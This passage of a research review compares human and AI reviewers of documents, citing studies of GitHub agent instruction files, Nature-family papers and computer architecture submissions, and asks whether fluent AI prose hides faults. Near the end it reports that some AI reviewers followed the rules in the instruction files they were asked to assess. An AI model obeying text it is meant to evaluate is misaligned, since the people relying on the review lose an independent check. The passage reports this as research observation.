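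These writers could notice such changes because they knew what they had meant, unlike someone reviewing another person's AI-assisted draft. Six interviewees are too few to show how common the problem is. Zhu and colleagues were also developing a tool for checking logic, so they had a reason to ask about it. All the interviewees had used AI for several rounds of revision on academic papers, and beginners might describe different difficulties.

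Checking logic across a document also takes much more work than checking individual sentences. The tenants' notice has six sentences, so a reader looking for contradictions has 15 pairs to compare. A report with 40 claims has 780 pairs. When Zhu and colleagues later tested their tool, two researchers compared 170 pairs of claims from 12 short academic texts and found a conflict or possible conflict in only 11 pairs. Most readers would give up long before making that many comparisons, especially if every sentence looked sound.

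### How smooth wording might hide faults

Misspellings and clumsy sentences may lead readers to suspect that a writer was careless and to read more closely. AI prose usually has few of these errors. Readers may also overrate a text that is easy to read and question its argument less. If both effects are real, people should miss more global problems in AI prose than in rougher writing with the same global problems.

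There is some evidence that difficulty makes people read more carefully. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people fail to notice that it should be Noah, though they know the story (the "Moses illusion"). According to *Is less readable liked better?*, a study of fonts and poetry, the psychologists Song and Schwarz found that people were more likely to notice the mistake when the question was in a hard-to-read font. However, *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* lists several other studies that failed to find or replicate such benefits.

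Easy reading can even help people detect faults. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* describes an experiment in which people who saw a health infographic were better at identifying false health news than people who read an ordinary news story. Perhaps the infographic left them more attention for judging the content. A draft without spelling mistakes could likewise help a novice who would otherwise spend all their time correcting them. Unlike a misspelling, a font also gives no evidence of how careful the writer was.

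A surface error can prompt closer reading only if the reader notices it. Most of the doctors did not notice the misspelled drug name, so it could not make them suspicious of the reply.

Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific passages that AI had improved, most strongly for clarity and excitement. They also slightly preferred the AI versions for authenticity, although the AI wasn't told to improve it. This fits the idea that smoother wording raises readers' opinion of other qualities. But raters still preferred a substantial share of the human originals, and the AI versions may actually have been clearer.

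Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested more directly whether readers reward easy prose that leaves out content. They showed 306 people English texts along with what looked like the results of translating them into Chinese and back. Some people saw an AI paraphrase designed to be easy to read, and others a version that a researcher had revised to restore lost content. Participants rated the output's quality on a seven-point scale, with the original beside it.

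For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher than the easier one. For difficult passages by the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius, the two versions scored almost the same, although the easier one shared far fewer content words with the original. Restoring content apparently did not raise ratings when the original was hard to follow. But if ease itself raised judged quality, readers should have preferred the easier version, and they did not. Mao and colleagues used only two texts of each kind and tested the two versions in separate periods, so the difference between simple and difficult texts needs to be tested again.

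Earlier research cited by Mao and colleagues is closer to the hypothesis. Martindale and Carpuat found that people reacted strongly to clumsy machine translations but were much less sensitive to fluent ones that failed to convey the full meaning. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that another aspect of wording, emotional framing by AI, made people worse at detecting fallacies.

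AI prose can also be hard to read. A task force at the journal *Organization Science* found that submissions had become much harder to read as the use of AI grew, with longer words and more complex sentences. Newport reports in *Easy is Overrated* that scores for reading ease fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Such prose can be grammatical and still exhausting, and it may hide faults by making the argument hard to follow, as with the passages by Marcus Aurelius.

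Peer reviewers seem to recognise some of these weak papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints. Those with more complex language were more likely to reach publication if they were written without AI, but less likely if they showed signs of AI assistance. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

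Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". But they measured quality by publication and reviewers' scores, so reviewers must have found something to dislike in these papers. If the language had fully hidden the weaknesses, the papers would have scored well and the researchers would have counted them as good. Reviewers may also have marked some papers down for their prose, regardless of the quality of the science.

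### No direct comparison of experts and novices

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how well experts and novices find planted faults of argument or structure in documents written by AI. Neither the doctors' study nor the literature reviews included novices, and only the doctors' study had planted errors. We therefore don't know whether experts find more global problems than novices in AI drafts, as they did in older studies.

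*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) comes closest to comparing trained and untrained readers. Readers who had been taught logical reasoning gave an AI text an average of 3.46, and those who hadn't gave it 3.56, not a significant difference. The taught readers gave a second text a significantly lower score, 3.78 against 4.20. But brief instruction does not make someone an expert, and a rating does not show which faults a reader found. At least 90 percent of each group recognised the AI text as AI-written, so their opinions of AI may have influenced their scores.

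For *FLAWS* (2025), AI systems identified the main claims in 623 scientific papers and inserted errors that undermined them, to test whether other AI systems could find the errors. Researchers could plant faults in an AI-written report in the same way, then ask both specialists and students to find and explain them. Some readers would get a fluent version and others a clumsy one with the same faults, and half of each group would believe that a person had written it. If fluency hides faults, readers of the clumsy version should find more of them, whoever they think wrote it. If readers miss faults because they trust AI, those who think a person wrote the report should find more in both versions.

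## Human and AI reviewers comment on the same documents

People who check AI drafts miss many of the faults in them, and AI systems can now review documents too. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied comments that people and AI made on the same kind of document on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss software. The documents were agent instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a project, for example which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. The files are ordinary prose, so no automatic test can show whether an instruction is true or necessary.

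Yang and colleagues collected 2,870 pull requests that added or changed an instruction file in 2,246 popular projects. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before the project accepts it. About a third showed explicit signs that AI had written the change or helped with it. The true share is probably higher, since people don't always disclose their use of AI. Only 1,200 received a comment on the instruction file. Most of the pull requests also changed other files, often code, and reviewers frequently discussed only those.

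### What people and AI commented on

Two of the researchers read about 300 pull requests and listed 16 concerns. They then separately coded nearly all of the 1,200, without seeing who had written each comment, and settled their disagreements afterwards. They agreed very well on whether a comment raised any concern, and less well on which one. The professional editors of AI paragraphs likewise agreed more about where a fault was than about what kind it was.

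These are the shares of the 2,687 human comments and 2,042 AI comments that raised each of several main concerns. The levels, local or global, are approximate because Yang and colleagues did not sort concerns that way.

| What the comment questioned | Usual level | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, grammar, formatting or layout | Local | 2.8 percent | 19.0 percent |
| A command, link or file reference that does not work | Local | 5.1 percent | 8.2 percent |
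| A conflict with another rule or project file | Between local and global | 4.5 percent | 11.6 percent |
| A wrong fact about the project | Either | 7.8 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Something missing that the agent needs | Often global | 24.6 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Content in the wrong place, for the wrong reader, of little value or unwarranted | Mostly global | 14.3 percent | 1.5 percent |

The last row adds up four of the 16 concerns, and may count a few comments twice because a comment could raise two concerns.

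Many comments raised no concern. About 40 percent of the AI comments only summarised the change, and 19 percent of the human ones only approved it. Among the comments that did raise a concern, about a third of the AI comments and 4 percent of the human ones were about formatting. Missing content was the concern in about 9 percent of the AI comments and a third of the human ones.

Besides commenting on single words, AI reviewers pointed out conflicts between statements, like the one about hot water in the tenants' notice, more often than people did. One AI reviewer noticed that an instruction file and another project file required different versions of the same software. People more often asked whether an instruction belonged in the file. One wrote, "it's not for Claude, it's for the maintainer". That instruction had the same kind of fault as a tenants' notice written for the landlord.

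The shares reflect what reviewers chose to mention, which may differ from what they could find. A person who sees a typo may leave it for someone else and comment only on a missing command. As with counts of revisions, many comments on small problems also lower the share of comments on larger ones.

Both people and AI reviewed 446 of the pull requests, and 139 of those contained an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of the 139 (78 percent), a person raised at least one concern that the AI reviewer missed. Yang and colleagues do not report how often AI raised a concern that people missed. The percentage would also rise if people raised more concerns, even if AI were no worse at catching each one. For example, an AI reviewer with an even chance of catching each of three concerns would miss at least one 87.5 percent of the time.

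### Recovering 1,912 human concerns

AI reviewers on GitHub may comment on formatting because of how projects set them up. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the built-in review functions of three AI coding products on 446 pull requests in which people had raised concerns. The products were Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each had access to the whole project as it stood during the original review, but not to the web.

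Two judges then compared the AI reviews with 1,912 concerns raised by human reviewers. A judge could count a concern as recovered only by quoting a continuous passage from the AI review that raised the same concern in the same direction. The wording and suggested remedy could differ, but praise or neutral description did not count. For the tenants' notice, "Put the request for a key first" would match a person's complaint that the request came too late, but "The notice asks tenants for a key" would not, because it only describes the notice.

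OpenCode recovered 75 concerns, Claude Code 62 and Codex 25. Together they recovered 132 of the 1,912 concerns, or 6.9 percent, and they recovered none in 347 of the 446 pull requests.

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI is "structurally blind" to concerns that depend on human judgement. The results by category give only partial support to that conclusion:

| Human concern | Number raised by people | Most recovered by any one product |
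|---|---|---|
| Spelling, grammar, formatting or layout | 76 | 2 (3 percent) |
| Conflict with another rule or project file | 111 | 8 (7 percent) |
| Missing content | 648 | 27 (4 percent) |
| Trivial or low-value content | 146 | 1 (1 percent) |
| A rule or file that perhaps should not exist | 98 | 5 (5 percent) |

The products did very badly on trivial content, but they recovered a slightly larger share of the concerns about missing content and unwarranted rules than of those about formatting. They missed nearly everything that people raised, at every level, so the test doesn't show that they were good at finding local problems and bad at finding global ones.

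The missed concerns were not mostly trivial. Among the concerns whose outcome Yang and colleagues knew, the author of the change had acted on 71 percent of those that all three products missed, compared with 55 percent of those that the AI caught. These percentages are only a rough guide to importance, since authors may act on a request because it is easy.

### Whether human concerns are a fair standard

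Yang and colleagues checked the human reviewers' 1,987 concerns against the project, the author's response and information on the web. They rejected only 25, so nearly all the points on the list are valid. But as with planted problems, a reviewer gets no credit for a real fault that isn't on the list. The recovery rate measures how much AI reviews overlap with human ones, and AI reviews with a low rate can still be useful.

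In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested four AI code reviewers on 184 pull requests. Each raised between 20 and 32 percent of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. The AI reviewers mostly criticised other things, but two people who examined 92 of their comments judged 84 percent useful.

A second human reviewer would also miss many of the first one's concerns. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many for instruction files, so nobody knows how far below an ordinary person the AI products fell. Researchers in a larger study of scientific papers did measure this, and they asked experts to judge AI and human criticisms by the same standards.

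### Forty-five scientists judge the reviews

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the same early versions of the papers. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

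| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, important and well-supported criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated person | 92.3 percent | 48.2 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 percent | 53.1 percent |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 percent | 50.2 percent |
| Worst-rated person | 79.1 percent | 36.2 percent |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best-rated people, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best-rated people was statistically significant.

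The instructions probably account for some of that lead. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms and leave out minor or cosmetic issues. The human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms, and a person who reports two serious flaws and seven small ones will have a low percentage of important criticisms. Importance is also hard to judge. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its importance only 60 percent of the time.

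About 26 percent of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82 percent of those new criticisms were correct, so roughly a fifth of all the AI criticisms were both correct and new. A test like the one on instruction files would have given them no credit.

A single AI reviewer raised about 27 percent of a person's criticisms, close to the 26 percent that another person raised. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper as 83 percent of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46 percent of cases. An author who relied on them would often look at the figure or paragraph a person had criticized but fix a different problem.

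The scientists also praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and for reading the computer code submitted with papers, a task that one scientist said took too long to do regularly. Their most frequent complaint was that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. In 37 comments, they objected that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. A high share of comments about missing content therefore does not always mean that a reviewer is perceptive.

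### Reviews of computer architecture papers

In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 submissions to conferences on computer architecture, the design of computer hardware. The submissions came from Wu's own research. Ten AI reviewers, all using Claude Opus 4.7 but with different specialities and reviewing styles, commented on each paper. On average, they raised 85 percent of the concerns that the human reviewers had raised.

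These AI reviewers recovered 96 percent of the major concerns, 86 percent of the moderate ones and 41 percent of the minor ones. Severity is not the same as level, since one wrong symbol in an equation can ruin a paper and a clumsy order of sections may do little harm. But the reviewers clearly weren't focusing only on small corrections.

The 85 percent figure depends on a generous definition of a match. An AI judge scored the similarity of each pair of comments from 0 to 1, and Wu counted any score of 0.35 or higher as a match, even if the comments only approached the same issue from a related angle. The ten AI reviewers also made about 94 comments per paper, compared with about 34 from people, so they had many chances to match a human comment. With four AI reviewers and about 38 comments per paper, recovery fell to 72 percent.

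On average, 29 AI comments per paper matched no human concern. Wu calls these false alarms but notes that some may be valid points that people never wrote down. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Wu did not ask experts to check them.

Neither study chose its papers as examples of AI prose. The papers reviewed for Kim and colleagues appeared between 2020 and 2025, and the submissions Wu studied cover seven years. The results show what AI reviewers can find in scientific papers, but not whether fluent AI writing makes problems harder for AI or human reviewers to notice.

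### Differences between models

The AI reviewers recovered 7 percent of human concerns about instruction files and 85 percent of those about computer architecture papers. A difference in the models cannot explain most of that gap, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 took part in tests of both kinds of document. It also took part in a later test that Kim and colleagues ran on 78 of their papers:

| Documents | How Sonnet 4.6 reviewed them | What counted as a match | Human concerns recovered |
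|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | One review by Claude Code | The same concern, with a supporting quotation | 3 percent |
| Nature-family papers | One review with at most five criticisms | The same criticism | 30 percent |
| Computer architecture papers | Ten reviews with five to ten comments each | The same or a related point | 77 percent |

In the Nature-family test, Kim and colleagues counted only human criticisms that the scientists had judged correct, important and well supported. Those criticisms may have been easier to recover, so the three percentages don't fairly rank the documents by difficulty. They do show how much one model's result depends on the test.

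Results within a single test still depend on the model. In Wu's study, Opus 4.7 recovered 85 percent of the concerns and Sonnet 4.6 recovered 77 percent. For *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 AI research papers and found that replacing a GPT model with Claude Sonnet 4 considerably improved an existing review system. Their own system, which also used Sonnet 4, did even better. It outlined the paper, then read it closely before writing a review, much as expert revisers read the whole text before changing anything.

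Teo and colleagues' system caught more than 70 percent of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claim, and a smaller share of those in less central details. This supports Wu's finding that AI reviewers can do best on central problems. But AI had written the contradictions, and some fit awkwardly into the surrounding text. In papers that authors had withdrawn because of real errors, the system found the stated error only 16 percent of the time, or 26 percent when the judge also accepted similar errors.

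### Instructions to the reviewer

There is good evidence that instructions affect what AI reviewers report. When Kim and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from 5 criticisms to 15, it recovered 42 percent of the human criticisms they were looking for, up from 27 percent. The share of its criticisms that met their standards did not fall, so the lower limit had kept good criticisms out of the review.

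A similar restriction may have affected the test on instruction files. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* says that the service reports only the two most serious classes of problem, and that users must ask it to flag typos in documentation. That would help explain why Codex recovered none of the 76 human concerns about formatting. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues ran Codex on reconstructed projects and may not have used the GitHub service's settings.

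Yang and colleagues found that nearly a third of Codex's reviews were very short dismissals that did not discuss the instructions. OpenCode and Claude Code wrote fuller reviews but still recovered less than 4 percent each, so such dismissals cannot fully explain the low recovery rates. Like the students in the eight-minute experiments, AI reviewers might do better if told to look for missing content and unnecessary rules. Yang and colleagues recommend designing reviewers around such concerns but did not test whether this helps.

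### The kind of document

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of document matters too. Codex recovered 20 percent of human concerns about code but 1 percent of those about instruction files, and Claude Code recovered 32 and 3 percent. The comparison favours code, however, because Zhang and colleagues turned each human concern into an automatic test. They counted a concern as recovered if an AI agent, following the review, changed the code so that the test passed. They kept only 234 of 1,313 human comments, partly because many could not be turned into reliable tests. They would seldom have kept a concern such as "should this rule exist?"

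Even within code, the AI reviewers recovered more concerns about incorrect behaviour and unusual inputs than about design and documentation. What people comment on also varies with the document. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) analysed 18,000 code reviews and found that 44 percent of human comments concerned correctness and reliability, while fewer than 4 percent concerned the overall design. Teo and colleagues found that people reviewing scientific papers commented more on clarity and novelty, while the team's AI system concentrated on whether the work was valid. So human reviewers do not always focus on the larger questions while AI reviewers focus on the wording.

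Instruction files may also influence an AI reviewer directly. A coding agent normally reads such a file as instructions for itself, and Yang and colleagues saw some reviewers follow the rules they were supposed to assess. An agent that follows a rule may be less likely to question whether the rule should exist. This is plausible, but Yang and colleagues did not compare reviews with and without this effect.

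### Knowledge that is not on the page

A reviewer may also need to know things that nobody has written down. Kim and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A scientist replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such information internally and does not expect authors to publish it. The details were missing, as the AI reviewer said, but that was not a fault in the paper.

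OpenAI tested how writing down a software project's unwritten rules affects AI code review. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a message name that looks safe to change but that another service depends on. Codex found 98 percent of the problems it was supposed to report when it had such rules, compared with 58 percent without them. OpenAI was testing its own product, and on code rather than prose, but the result is direct evidence that missing knowledge can limit an AI reviewer.

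The AI products could read the whole project, so missing knowledge does not explain all of their failures on instruction files. People had raised 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that the instructions mentioned but that had never existed in the project. The three products raised none of these concerns. OpenCode praised one file for telling agents to avoid an old folder, although the project had no such folder.

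Srikanth's rules may have helped for the same reason. A written rule gives the reviewer a fact about the project, but it also identifies something to check. Codex might have found some of the extra problems if someone had told it where to look without giving it any new facts about the project.
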